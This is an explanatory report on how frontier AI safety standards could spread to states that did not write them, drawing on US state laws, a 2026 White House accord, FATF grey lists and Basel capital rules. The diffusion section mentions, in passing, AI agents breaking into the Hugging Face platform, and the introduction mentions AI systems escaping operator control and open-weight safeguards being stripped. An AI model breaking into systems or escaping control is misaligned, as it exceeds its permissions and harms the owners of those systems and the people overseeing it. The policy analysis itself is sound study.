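# How frontier AI safety standards might spread to states that did not write them

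## Frontier AI safety standards and the ways rules spread between states

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier AI safety standard is a rule or agreed practice meant to prevent severe harm from these models, such as a large cyberattack, help with a biological weapon, or a system that its operators can no longer control. A few governments and companies write these standards, and most states take no part, though people use the models almost everywhere and data centres in a growing number of countries run them. Some models also have open weights, which means anyone can download the trained parameters and run a copy beyond the maker's control.

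An author state is one that helped write a standard. An outside state is one that others ask or press to apply a standard it did not help write. The case for involving outside states is that national rules contain the risks of AI poorly. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that national regulation may fail even inside the state that passes it, because residents can use AI products from abroad and be harmed by accidents and misuse abroad. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) adds that checking compliance will probably require help from several countries, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global, and that states competing with each other may neglect safety.

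The number of states that matter is also likely to grow. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later. A rule that initially covered every capable developer would by then miss many of them.

### Hosts, users and possible havens

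States that did not write the standards contribute to the risk in different ways, so a standard that makes sense in one may have nothing to apply to in another.

Some states that did not write the standards host large data centres, and the United Arab Emirates is the clearest example. Its AI company G42 runs what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, a set of controls on sensitive technology that follows security and governance requirements agreed with the United States. UAE Preferred's *US UAE AI Acceleration Working Group Deepens Ironclad Partnership* reports that both governments regard it as a gold standard, though both are parties to the arrangement. A host state needs rules against the theft of chips and model parameters, a record of who trains or runs what on its soil, and a duty on operators to report incidents. If a developer trains a new frontier model there, the host also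 needs the testing and audit rules that apply to developers at home, because a secure data centre can still hold an untested model.

Far more states only use frontier models than develop them. Malawi, for instance, has no company that trains them, and Malawians access them over the internet from servers abroad. A Malawian law ordering frontier developers to publish safety plans would apply to no local developer. More modest standards would be useful to such a state, which needs a way to report incidents to developers and other governments, and officials who can interpret test results before a ministry or bank comes to depend on a model. It also needs to be able to act against anyone who downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and misuses it within the country, because only local authorities can do so.

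Other states could become havens for developers fleeing stricter rules. For AI this is still mostly a concern rather than something that has been observed, but there is an example from the crypto industry. In 2021 the exchange FTX moved its headquarters from Hong Kong to the Bahamas, which had passed a law for digital-asset businesses the year before. A possible haven would need the full set of developer standards, because a gap in them would attract developers. It might have no frontier developers when it adopts the standards, so it would be giving up a possible future industry while most of the safety benefit went to people in other countries. A host can also become a haven if it has plenty of power and capital and keeps its rules lighter than those of the author states.

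### What there is to spread in December 2026

Four practices make up most of what an outside state could adopt. In a published safety framework, a developer states which dangerous abilities it looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Before release, the finished model is tested for those abilities. A government learns from incident reports when something has gone wrong, and in an outside audit, someone independent checks that the developer's controls work.

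The United States, home to most of the companies concerned, has put these practices partly into state law and partly into promises. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) gives the terms of the New York and California laws, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) gives those of the Illinois audit rule. The sources for the federal side are *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), and *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (ARI, 2026), an appeal to the president from advocates of AI policy.

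| Instrument | Status | What it asks of developers | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law | Published safety framework; incident reports within 15 days; protection for whistleblowers | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Law | Published safety framework; reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
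| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | Takes effect at the start of 2027; audits from 2028 |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary | Internal controls, an internal safety team, an external auditor, a board committee | Team, auditor and a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, with a board review as an aim for the same date |
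| Federal review of frontier models, under an order of 2 June 2026 | Voluntary | Priority access for the federal government | Terms still unpublished on 9 September 2026 |

The state laws target very large companies. New York's duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small laboratory with a dangerous model could escape them, and a country that copied the text word for word might cover none of its own firms. These laws are also unusual. Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that state legislators are mostly working on narrower matters such as chatbots and automated decisions, while Congress remains at an impasse and the president opposes federal legislation.

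That leaves the Accord as the main federal instrument. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super Intelligence" in the title is the administration's word for AI. Compton (2026) reports in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that an order of the same day made it the preferred federal term. Mascellino describes four layers of control in the two-page text. Companies monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the faults it finds. An external auditor or evaluator checks again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

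Nothing enforces the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the message to the companies as press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. The original text had no dates; those came from a meeting between the companies and the government's AI task force in early December. Stan points out that the companies still have a deadline only for hiring an auditor, not for the auditor to finish. A contract signed on 31 December would satisfy the pledge. Still, the Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg told reporters that it was "a start".

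Testing before release is the hardest of the four practices to pass on. Scholefield and colleagues find that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI all report testing for some dangerous abilities, but that nobody yet knows how to build tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. Small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift the results considerably. They quote the British government's AI institute, which warned in 2024 that its evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Foreign governments would also struggle to adopt the American federal review because its terms were confidential when the coalition wrote to the president in September.

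Any parliament can borrow the wording of the California, New York or Illinois laws, or of the European Union's AI Act, which is also binding. The Accord, however, is a set of promises by six American companies to the American president, and none of its four layers, as Mascellino sets them out, gives another government a right to see what an auditor finds. Washington is also not recruiting other states to a global safety regime. At the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026, its delegation promoted the export of American AI and, in the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), rejected global governance in the name of national sovereignty. Washington does hold talks with China, but other states are not included. If American standards reach outside states, they will mostly have to do so by means other than a treaty.

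### Four mechanisms of diffusion

Political scientists call the spread of a policy from one state to others diffusion. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) define it in *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the spread of markets and democracy. By their definition, diffusion happens when earlier choices in other countries systematically affect what a government decides, sometimes through an international organisation or a private actor. The rival explanation for similar policies is that each government decided independently. If ten parliaments had passed incident-reporting laws after OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform in July 2026, they might all have been reacting to the same news rather than following one another.

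Competition law, which restrains cartels and monopolies, shows that a rule can spread slowly for decades and then quickly. The United States passed the Sherman Act in 1890. According to *The International Diffusion of Competition Laws*, about twenty countries had such laws in 1980 and over a hundred had them in 2006. Simmons and colleagues find a similar pattern for privatisation, open capital markets and democracy, in which a few countries adopt hesitantly at first, many follow quickly, and adoption then levels off. They distinguish four mechanisms that can produce this pattern, and *Transnational diffusion*, a later review, sorts the evidence under the same four.

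Coercion is the use of power to get a weaker state to adopt a policy it would otherwise have refused. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) coerces in this sense when it lends to a government in financial trouble only on condition that the government sells off state companies. Military threats also count, as does a monopoly on information or expertise, which is relevant to frontier AI because few governments can test a frontier model themselves. Simmons and colleagues set a demanding standard of proof, which requires a researcher to identify who did the coercing, show that they wanted the policy, and show that the adopting states depended on them.

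Competition can spread rules between states that want the same investors or customers. If one government cuts its tax on company profits, for example, its neighbour may follow for fear of losing factories. Strict rules can survive as long as rival locations are about equally strict. Once one loosens its rules, the others have reason to follow, and Simmons and colleagues note that this holds even if investors merely believe the looser rules are better for them. The fear of AI havens rests on this theory. However, the evidence that states compete by loosening rules is weaker than commonly assumed, and the studies Simmons and colleagues cite on whether open economies cut social spending to compete have mixed results. Competition could also raise standards if foreign customers came to prefer models from countries with serious audits.

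When a government learns from other states, their choices change its beliefs but not its incentives. For example, a finance ministry sees that a neighbour's pension reform has lowered the neighbour's deficit, concludes that the reform works, and tries it. In the strict version of the theory, governments weigh all the available evidence and revise their estimates step by step, a process known as Bayesian updating. In practice, officials have less time, so they look at a few famous successes, or at countries whose officials they already know, and can draw the wrong lesson. Any kind of learning is difficult with frontier AI safety standards because they aim to prevent rare and severe events, so a year without such an event in California is weak evidence that the state's law prevented anything.

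A government emulates when it copies respected states to gain standing, adopting a policy because that is what modern states do, with little regard to whether it has worked. Scholefield and colleagues count AI safety institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. A government that opened its own institute to join this group, before it had any staff able to test a model, would be emulating. If it instead opened the institute after studying what the British one had found, that would be learning, though the two can look identical from outside.

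Most actual cases involve more than one mechanism. The IMF attaches conditions to loans and also runs a research department that spreads the lessons of earlier reformers, so a borrower may yield to pressure and change its mind in the same year. Simmons and colleagues also cite the political scientist James Vreeland, who argues that governments often take IMF loans because they want someone else to impose reforms that they favour themselves. Pressure can work even when no one intends it. When the United States and Canada agreed on free trade, Mexico faced a changed market whatever it did, and opened its own economy. Simmons and colleagues call this "soft" coercion, in which powerful states settle on a rule and weaker ones are worse off if they don't follow it.

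"Voluntary" and "coercive" are therefore two ends of a scale, and a state's place on it depends mainly on what it would lose by refusing and how easily it could get the same thing elsewhere. Nobody forced the Emirates to accept American security terms, but refusing would have put their access to American technology at risk, and few other suppliers could have replaced it. In finance, the lists of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standard against money laundering, are towards the coercive end. The Basel standards on bank capital are more voluntary, since they have no legal force until a state adopts them. Even so, Simmons and colleagues class the Basel Accord as a focal point that weaker countries are expected to accept.

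### Reach, depth and consent

How well a channel spreads safety standards depends partly on how many states adopt them and which ones. Adoption is easy to count, as the figures for competition law show, but for AI the count can be misleading. Adoption by fifty states that use AI but have no developers may add less safety than adoption by one state where developers might otherwise move to avoid the standards.

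Adopting a standard does not always change practice. A state can pass the required law without enforcing it, which is paper compliance, or adopt only the convenient parts of a standard, which is selective adoption. A count of a hundred competition laws, for example, does not show how many cartels the authorities broke up. For frontier AI, the signs of real change would be auditors with access to the models, incident reports that lead to repairs, and releases that companies delayed because of test results. Ho and colleagues treat setting standards, helping states to carry them out and monitoring compliance as distinct jobs for international bodies. In 2023 they found early work on standards but little support, oversight or certification. The Accord's open-ended audits suggest that even the states that write standards have not settled how to monitor their own companies.

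The remaining test is fairness, which depends on whether the states bound by a standard had a say in it and whether they get a reasonable share of the benefits for the costs they carry. A user state may have to pay for inspectors and training from a small budget, while the companies it helps to make safer earn their profits abroad. Ho and colleagues expect that the economic gains from commercial AI could go mainly to developed countries, and that poor internet service, scarce computing power and a lack of training will keep many societies from using it fully. One of the institutions they propose, a Frontier AI Collaborative, would widen access to advanced AI. They also suggest, more speculatively, that a share in the benefits could give states a reason to join a safety regime. Offering access in return for joining would be fairer than only demanding compliance, but it would also give the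 states that control the technology one more thing to withhold.

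## FATF blacklists and grey lists: how they work and whether they change behaviour

FATF began in 1989 as a one-year project of the G7, which wanted to stop drug traffickers from passing their profits through ordinary banks. The European Commission and eight countries outside the G7, including Australia, Spain and Switzerland, helped to set it up (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Inter-American Development Bank working paper). In 1990 FATF published forty recommendations for national law, such as making money laundering a crime and requiring banks to check who their customers are and report suspicious payments.

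FATF continued beyond its planned year, and members extended its work to terrorist financing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later to the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It still has only about 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to its recommendations. A jurisdiction is any territory with its own financial law, so the British Virgin Islands counts separately from Britain. Most of these jurisdictions belong to one of nine regional bodies modelled on FATF, whose members accept the same rules and reviews. No treaty obliges them to, and most had no part in writing the rules. This makes FATF the best-documented case of outside states coming under pressure to apply a standard, and several proposals for an AI body copy it.

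### From peer review to public lists

FATF began without public lists. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020), in *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, write that in 1991 members could not agree even on a white list of states with strong controls. Members relied instead on mutual evaluation, in which experts from other countries review a state's laws and practice. The closest thing to enforcement was a recommendation to take extreme care in dealings with financial firms from states that fell short. When two members, Austria and Turkey, kept breaking the rules, FATF developed a procedure of warnings, public naming and possible expulsion.

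In 2000 FATF members began a list of Non-Cooperative Countries and Territories outside the group. Case-Ruchala and Nance count 16 jurisdictions listed in the first four months and 8 more the following year. Members added none after 2002 and had removed them all by 2006. They then suspended the process, largely because the IMF and the World Bank strongly criticised it. FATF considered the list a success, but Case-Ruchala and Nance are less impressed, since some listed jurisdictions complied, others complied in part, and others did not comply at all.

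The present system began in 2007, when a new review group started drawing up lists from the mutual evaluation reports, and took roughly its current form in 2010. Case-Ruchala and Nance read the repeated redesigns as a sign that the earlier versions had disappointed members. The change also made the lists easier to justify, because a state is now listed after a detailed review in which it can respond.

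### From evaluation to removal

A FATF review takes at least about a year, based on the minimum periods that Lagarda and Verastegui describe. FATF's secretariat and the country agree on a timetable at least six months before the evaluators visit. The secretariat then picks a team of about five experts, with at least one each from law, finance and law enforcement. The country sends them its laws and data, and has to show both that the right rules exist and that they work. The team spends about ten working days in the country. The evaluators then spend at least 27 weeks drafting their report and arguing over it with the government, before the plenary, the meeting of FATF's members, settles the final text.

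If the report reveals serious faults, the plenary may put the state on one of two lists, which it updates every February, June and October. A state goes on the grey list when it accepts the faults and commits to an action plan with deadlines. FATF's *grey list* (2026) calls this "increased monitoring", because the state must keep reporting its progress. The blacklist is for states that have done too little or refuse to cooperate.

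To get off the grey list, a state must complete its plan and then satisfy inspectors during an on-site visit. FATF listed Monaco in June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). Two years later it gave Monaco's reforms preliminary approval, but the country still faced an on-site assessment (Tanti, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, 2026). FATF removed Monaco on 30 October 2026, 28 months after listing it. Besides passing new laws, a state must show inspectors "the necessary political commitment and institutional capacity to sustain implementation" (quoted in *The Fight Against Money Laundering and Terrorist Financing*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva).

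FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco from the grey list on the same day in October, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026), which carries a notice from the US Treasury's financial crime unit. The list had 22 names in June, according to FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026). The removals leave 18, assuming that FATF added none in October, and the notice mentions no additions.

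| List | Members after 30 October 2026 | What FATF asks of other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklist, with countermeasures | Iran, North Korea | Effective countermeasures against the state |
| Blacklist, without countermeasures | Myanmar | Enhanced due diligence, meaning closer checks on customers and payments |
| Grey list | Angola, Bolivia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, British Virgin Islands, Cameroon, Haiti, Iraq, Kenya, Kuwait, Laos, Lebanon, Nepal, Papua New Guinea, South Sudan, Syria, Venezuela, Vietnam, Yemen | No restrictions on transactions |

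The grey list changes quickly, with at least ten jurisdictions leaving in about a year. Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa left in October 2025 (New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs, *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring*, 2025). The same department's June 2026 notice reports that Algeria and Namibia left while Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq joined. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) reports four more departures. Other states are stuck on the list, and the same article reports that FATF put Vietnam on notice in October for slow reform.

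National law determines what the lists require of banks, and it can change. HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) explains that British firms once had to make enhanced checks on customers from "high risk third countries". Since 30 June 2026, the automatic duty has covered only blacklisted countries. A British bank must still make enhanced checks on a customer from a grey-listed country such as Kenya or Vietnam if it judges the risk to be high, but the listing alone no longer requires them.

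### Why a list might move a government

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, argues that banks' reactions give governments a reason to fear a grey listing, even if the listing itself restricts no transactions. A bank in Nepal that wants to pay a supplier in dollars usually needs an account with a larger bank abroad, known as a correspondent. The correspondent has clients in dozens of countries and cannot study the laws of each, so it may rely on FATF's judgement. When Nepal goes on the list, the correspondent may ask for more documents, hold up payments, lend less or close the account. The Nepali bank loses business and knows that the listing is the cause, so it has a reason to lobby its own government for the laws that FATF wants.

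Morse calls this market enforcement and gives two conditions for it. Banks and investors must regard FATF as a credible judge, and the listed states must be competing for their money. North Korea has little foreign banking left to lose, so further listings can hardly change its behaviour. FATF's credibility is also fragile. GCSP warns that member states have begun to politicise the lists, and a banker who thinks a listing is political has less reason to treat it as information about risk.

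Morse tested the argument in two ways. The first test compared how soon listed and unlisted states made terrorist financing a crime. Listed states did so faster, and the difference was larger for states with closer ties to foreign banks, as the theory predicts. The second test used quarterly figures from the Bank for International Settlements for 2010 to 2015 on what banks owe across borders, mostly deposits and debt securities. Allowing for inflation, growth, debt and other conditions, Morse found that a country's liabilities were about 14.5% lower in quarters when it was on a list than in quarters when it was not.

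The finding on laws is stronger than the finding on money, and Case-Ruchala and Nance dispute only the latter. But it doesn't show that banks were the cause. A listed state also gets regular progress reviews and an action plan that specifies which laws to pass, and these might lead its parliament to act faster even without pressure from banks. Morse's later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, which Zerden (2022) reviewed in *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, offers better evidence for the lobbying step. Morse found that industry groups in Thailand and the Philippines pressed for reform because they feared a listing.

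J. C. Sharman studied the same process from the perspective of small and developing states in *Power and Discourse in Policy Diffusion* (2008) and *The Bark Is the Bite* (2009). These states adopted the standard package of laws under outside pressure, out of worry for their reputation, and in imitation of states they regarded as respectable. Sharman found little evidence that the laws did them much good. Coercion, competition and emulation therefore all appear in this case, but learning, the fourth mechanism of diffusion, is largely missing.

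Sharman's explanation relies less on money leaving than Morse's does. In the 2009 article, a listing marks a country as a bad actor, and local business people who fear harm from that label push for reform. They may do so before any loss occurs, especially in financial centres that serve large, well-known institutions, which care about their reputations and may leave at the first sign of trouble. Single cases rarely settle which account is right. Nauru, for instance, changed its laws after a listing while it was also under a separate American embargo.

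### Does the money leave?

The largest estimate comes from an IMF study, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), in which Kida and Paetzold found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country was grey-listed. They used machine learning to choose which other economic conditions to control for. Lagarda and Verastegui, who build on this method, note that the effects varied considerably between countries and doubt that comparing flows before and after a listing can establish the cause.

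Their own study uses data from 2000 to 2024 on 86 countries, 45 of which spent time on the grey list. For each listing, they compare actual flows in a window of one to three quarters on either side of the date with those they would expect from the country's usual level, the state of the world economy and many other conditions. An algorithm again picks the conditions, keeping any that help to predict either the flows or the listing, which lowers the risk of overlooking something that affects both. Overall, they estimate that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP.

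To estimate how much of this happens at publication, they fit one trend to the quarters before the listing and another to the quarters from the listing onwards, then measure the gap between the two at the listing date. Banking inflows drop by about 1.25% of quarterly GDP at that point, and capital inflows by about 1.43%. As a check, they reassign the listings 500 times to other dates in FATF's calendar, and these false dates produce drops close to zero. When a country leaves the list, inflows recover only 40% to 70% of the earlier fall, perhaps because a correspondent bank that has closed an account is slow to open a new one.

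The harm is also greater in emerging and developing economies. In one set of estimates, banking inflows fell by 2.1% of quarterly GDP in those economies, compared with 0.9% in advanced ones.

Case-Ruchala and Nance doubt that the lists have a general effect. They reexamined Morse's data and noticed that the calculation had dropped every quarter with a missing control variable, leaving 656 of 3,288 observations and only 10 of the 47 listed countries. When they removed the controls but kept the small sample, the result hardly changed. When they then restored the other countries, the estimated fall shrank from about 14% to about 3%, too small to distinguish from zero. They concluded that the missing data had produced the effect. A second test, on foreign purchases of shares and bonds, also found nothing significant, although they had expected these investments to be the most likely to react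 because people can sell them quickly.

| Study | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kida and Paetzold | Capital inflows | Down 7.6% of GDP |
| Morse | Cross-border bank liabilities, 10 listed countries | About 14.5% lower while listed |
| Case-Ruchala and Nance | The same, 47 listed countries, no controls | About 3% lower, not significant |
| Lagarda and Verastegui | Banking and capital inflows, 45 listed countries | Down 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP around the listing |

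These results conflict less than they seem to. Lagarda and Verastegui measure new money coming in each quarter, whereas Morse, like Case-Ruchala and Nance, measures the total that banks owe, built up over years. If a country has a quarterly GDP of $5 billion and its banks owe foreigners $10 billion, a shortfall in inflows of 2% of quarterly GDP, or $100 million, leaves that total only 1% lower than it would have been. Case-Ruchala and Nance could easily miss a change of that size. The margin of error on their 3% estimate runs from a fall of about 6% to a rise of about 1%, so they can rule out Morse's 14.5% but not a modest loss. Their estimate for shares and bonds is so imprecise that it fits anything from a fall of a quarter to a rise of a sixth.

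Another reason for the disagreement is that lenders may act before a country is listed. Officials have a good idea of how an evaluation went by the time the team leaves, at least half a year before the plenary, and word can reach the banks. If a lender pulls out in March and FATF lists the country in October, comparing the quarters before and after October will show little change because the money had already gone. Lagarda and Verastegui therefore include the run-up to listing in the period they study. They also find that banking inflows fall more at the first public announcement (1.55%) than at the formal listing (1.25%). They think some of the fall comes only at the formal listing because many banks use automated screening software and update its country ratings only when FATF publishes.

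Early departures also complicate Morse's theory. Lenders who leave because evaluators found weak controls may be reacting to the weakness itself, and might have left without any list. None of these statistical methods fully solves the problem of selection, either. The governments with the most to lose have the strongest reason to reform in time, and those that do are never listed. The countries that are listed may be the ones a listing hurts least, or the ones too weak to avoid it. The threat of listing could therefore be a strong deterrent even if the measured effect of listing is small.

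The result also depends heavily on the choice of controls. When Lagarda and Verastegui adjust only for each country's usual level and for conditions common to all countries in a quarter, their estimate is negative but not significant, much as Case-Ruchala and Nance found. The effect becomes clear only after they add further controls, including American interest rates. Including those rates is a little puzzling, because they are the same for every country in a given quarter, so the adjustment for common conditions should already account for them. Adding controls can also remove countries with incomplete data from the calculation, which was the fault Case-Ruchala and Nance found in Morse's work. However, Lagarda and Verastegui repeated their analysis on a common set of countries and years and got similar but noisier results.

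The effect may also have changed over time. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) finds that listing was associated with worse economic and financial results mainly between 2008 and 2015, and in some cases with better ones later. From February 2016, FATF added only countries that had committed to a plan with a timetable, so a listing came with a promise of reform. An average over both periods would hide the difference between them.

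Banks use FATF's lists alongside many others. Case-Ruchala and Nance interviewed bank compliance staff, one of whom complained about the number of lists in use, including those from the US Treasury, the European Union, the Bank of England and the United Nations. Banks also buy software that looks up individual customers and their associates, and a list of whole countries is crude by comparison. Regulators expect the software to include FATF's list, but Case-Ruchala and Nance suspect that this is mostly a formality.

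By contrast, Collin and colleagues, in a study of payment messages summarised by Lagarda and Verastegui, found that listed countries received 7% to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. Taken together, the evidence suggests a modest fall in incoming money around the time of listing, mostly in poorer countries, and gives little support to the idea of wholesale capital flight. Some of the apparent fall may reflect people switching to money-transfer shops or cryptocurrency, which these figures leave out.

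A government's decision may depend less on the true figure than on the figure it believes. A German finance ministry official told Nance that the lists were critical because countries feared financial harm. When asked for an example, the official replied, "It's simply believed."

### When reform pays

A government that cares only about the cost of a listing should reform when the loss it expects to avoid is greater than the cost of reform:

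(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the chance of a listing if the government does nothing, p₁ is the chance if it reforms, L is the loss from being listed, and C is the burden of reform, including the expense of inspectors and computer systems and the anger of anyone who profits from secrecy.

For the invented country with a quarterly GDP of $5 billion, the IDB estimate implies that a listing reduces inflows by 1.3% to 2.6% of GDP, or $65 million to $130 million a quarter. The estimate is an average for the quarters around the listing, so multiplying it by all the quarters a country spends on the list would be a mistake. If the fall lasts three quarters, the country receives $195 million to $390 million less foreign money.

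L is smaller than this, because the country doesn't have to repay a loan it never receives. It loses only the profit, wages and trade that the money would have made possible. If that loss is ten cents for each missing dollar, L is between $19.5 million and $39 million. If reform would lower the chance of a listing from 80% to 20%, the expected saving is 60% of L, or $11.7 million to $23.4 million. A reform that costs $15 million would then be worth doing at the top of the IDB range but not at the bottom.

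These numbers are made up, apart from the range itself, but they show how much depends on the economists' dispute. If Case-Ruchala and Nance are right that there is no general effect, L is close to zero and fear of lost capital is a poor reason to reform. If the finance minister relies only on Kida and Paetzold, almost any reform looks worth its cost. A government that wants less money laundering for its own sake should subtract that benefit from C, but Sharman's finding that adopters gained little suggests that many small states would have little to subtract.

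A government that reforms in time to stay off the list avoids the whole loss of capital inflows, whereas a listed government recovers only $40 million to $70 million of every $100 million in lost inflows after it leaves the list. The threat of a listing should therefore give a government more reason to reform than the listing itself does, at least if the government cares only about capital.

### Laws without enforcement

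A state can often get by with passing rules it doesn't put into practice, which is easier than full reform. FATF tries to detect this by assessing states in two ways. For technical compliance, evaluators grade a state's laws and institutions against each of the forty recommendations. For effectiveness, they grade eleven practical results, such as whether the authorities investigate and convict money launderers and whether banks understand their risks.

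*Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) reports that 96% of states are compliant or largely compliant with FATF's recommendation to make money laundering a crime, but practice is much worse. A leak from HSBC's Swiss bank showed that its staff had helped clients hide €180.6 billion from tax authorities, and the Panama Papers exposed banks and law firms around the world that routinely broke the rules. Researchers who tested banks directly found that many failed to screen customers as the law requires. Wealthy countries were among the worst, so compliance that exists only on paper is not limited to poor states that FATF has pressured.

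The invented country has an incentive to pass laws without enforcing them. Suppose that doing so costs $3 million, instead of $15 million for real reform, and lowers the chance of a listing to 30%. Enforcing the laws would cost another $12 million and lower that chance by only ten more percentage points, which is worth at most $3.9 million, so the government leaves them unenforced.

If evaluators get better at detecting unenforced laws, so that a state with such laws still has a 70% chance of being listed, real reform reduces that chance by a further fifty points. At the top of the IDB range, this reduction is worth $19.5 million, which exceeds the extra $12 million cost, so the government enforces its laws. At the bottom of the range, it is worth only $9.75 million. Passing laws without enforcing them is not worthwhile there either, because it saves less than $2 million and costs $3 million.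 A government that considered only the money would therefore do nothing and accept the listing. Stricter evaluation increases compliance where a listing is costly enough, but elsewhere it may lead governments to stop passing even unenforced laws.

FATF's fifth round of evaluations takes the stricter approach, putting more weight on effectiveness. Lagarda and Verastegui date its start to late 2025 and expect it to last nearly six years. They also cite research by Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues (2025), who argue that listing can trap developing economies in cycles of superficial compliance, at an economic cost. Whether the new round can break such cycles depends on what evaluators can learn in about ten working days in the country. They can read statutes beforehand, but to judge whether banks turn away dirty money or prosecutors pursue well-connected suspects, they must rely on that visit and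 whatever records the government chooses to keep.

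## Basel banking rules: why states outside the committee adopt them

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision has no blacklist and sends no evaluators to states outside its membership, but by the late 1990s more than a hundred of those states had based their banking regulations on its first set of rules. Basel is therefore a closer precedent than FATF for safety standards that outside states have no formal obligation to apply. There are also good data on which parts of the rules these states adopted.

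The committee began with bank regulators from the G10, a group of rich economies. In 2009 it grew to 45 member institutions in 28 jurisdictions and admitted regulators from developing countries in the G20 for the first time, according to *Financial convergence in the financial periphery* (Jones and Zeitz, 2019). Brazil, China and South Korea, which had been adopting the committee's rules, began helping to write them, though most of the world's bank regulators still have no seat on the committee.

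States outside the Basel Committee have no duty to adopt its standards. The committee publishes reviews that compare national regulations with the agreed text, but only for its members. The main source on adoption elsewhere is a voluntary survey of regulators by the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements.

### What the rules require

A bank's capital is the money that belongs to its owners, mostly from shares and retained profits. It absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Basel I, agreed in 1988, set a minimum for it:

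capital ratio = capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%

To find its risk-weighted assets, a bank adds up its loans and investments, counting risky ones in full and safer ones only in part. Suppose a bank holds $200 million of government bonds with a weight of zero, $300 million of home loans with a weight of 50%, and $500 million of company loans with a weight of 100%:

(0 × 200) + (0.5 × 300) + (1 × 500) = $650 million

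With $60 million of capital, this bank has a ratio of 9.2% and passes. If companies then default on $15 million of loans, its capital falls to $45 million and its risk-weighted assets to $635 million. The ratio is now 7.1%, and the bank has to raise about $6 million from investors or lend less.

Basel I treated loans to sound and shaky companies much the same, and banks exploited this. Basel II, agreed in 2004, kept the 8% minimum but changed the risk weights. Under its simpler method, the weight on a loan depends on the borrower's credit rating. If companies that owe the invented bank $200 million had ratings good enough to halve the weight on their loans, the bank's risk-weighted assets would fall from $650 million to $550 million. Its capital ratio would rise from 9.2% to 10.9% without the bank raising any new money.

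Basel II also let banks estimate risk with their own internal models. *The Limits of Globalizing Basel Banking Standards* (Jones and Zeitz, 2017) reports that the accord cut the capital required of the largest banks in member countries by close to 30% in some cases, because the savings from the models outweighed a new charge for operational risks such as failed systems. The capital rules were the first of three "pillars". The second covered bank supervision, and the third covered what banks had to disclose to the public.

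The financial crisis of 2008 exposed weaknesses in these rules, and the committee agreed Basel III in stages from 2010. Basel III kept the 8% minimum but required more of it to be high-quality capital, and added a buffer of 2.5% above the minimum. A bank that dips into the buffer can keep operating but faces limits on dividends and bonuses. At 9.2%, the invented bank would face these limits until its capital reached about $68 million.

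Basel III also added a leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of total assets, regardless of their risk weights; the invented bank has 6%. The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to survive 30 days of stress. Other parts let regulators demand extra capital during a lending boom, or from banks whose failure would endanger the whole system.

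### Wide but selective adoption

Basel I reached about 120 countries by 2005, helped by the IMF and the World Bank, which encouraged every country to adopt it. Basel II and III also spread, but without a comparable campaign. Jones and Zeitz (2017) used the institute's surveys to track eighteen components of the two accords in 100 jurisdictions outside the committee. By 2015, 71 of those jurisdictions applied at least one part of Basel II, and 41 applied at least one part of Basel III.

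On average, jurisdictions had adopted only 3.5 of the ten components of Basel II and 1.3 of the eight components of Basel III. Adoption of Basel II varied widely, with 15 jurisdictions having at least eight components and 29 having none. Not all of the high adopters were rich. Bolivia and Serbia reported having all ten components, as did Norway and Taiwan.

| Component | Accord | Jurisdictions with it in 2015, out of 100 |
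|---|---|---|
| Capital rules for credit risk | Basel II | 59 |
| Capital rules for operational risk | Basel II | 57 |
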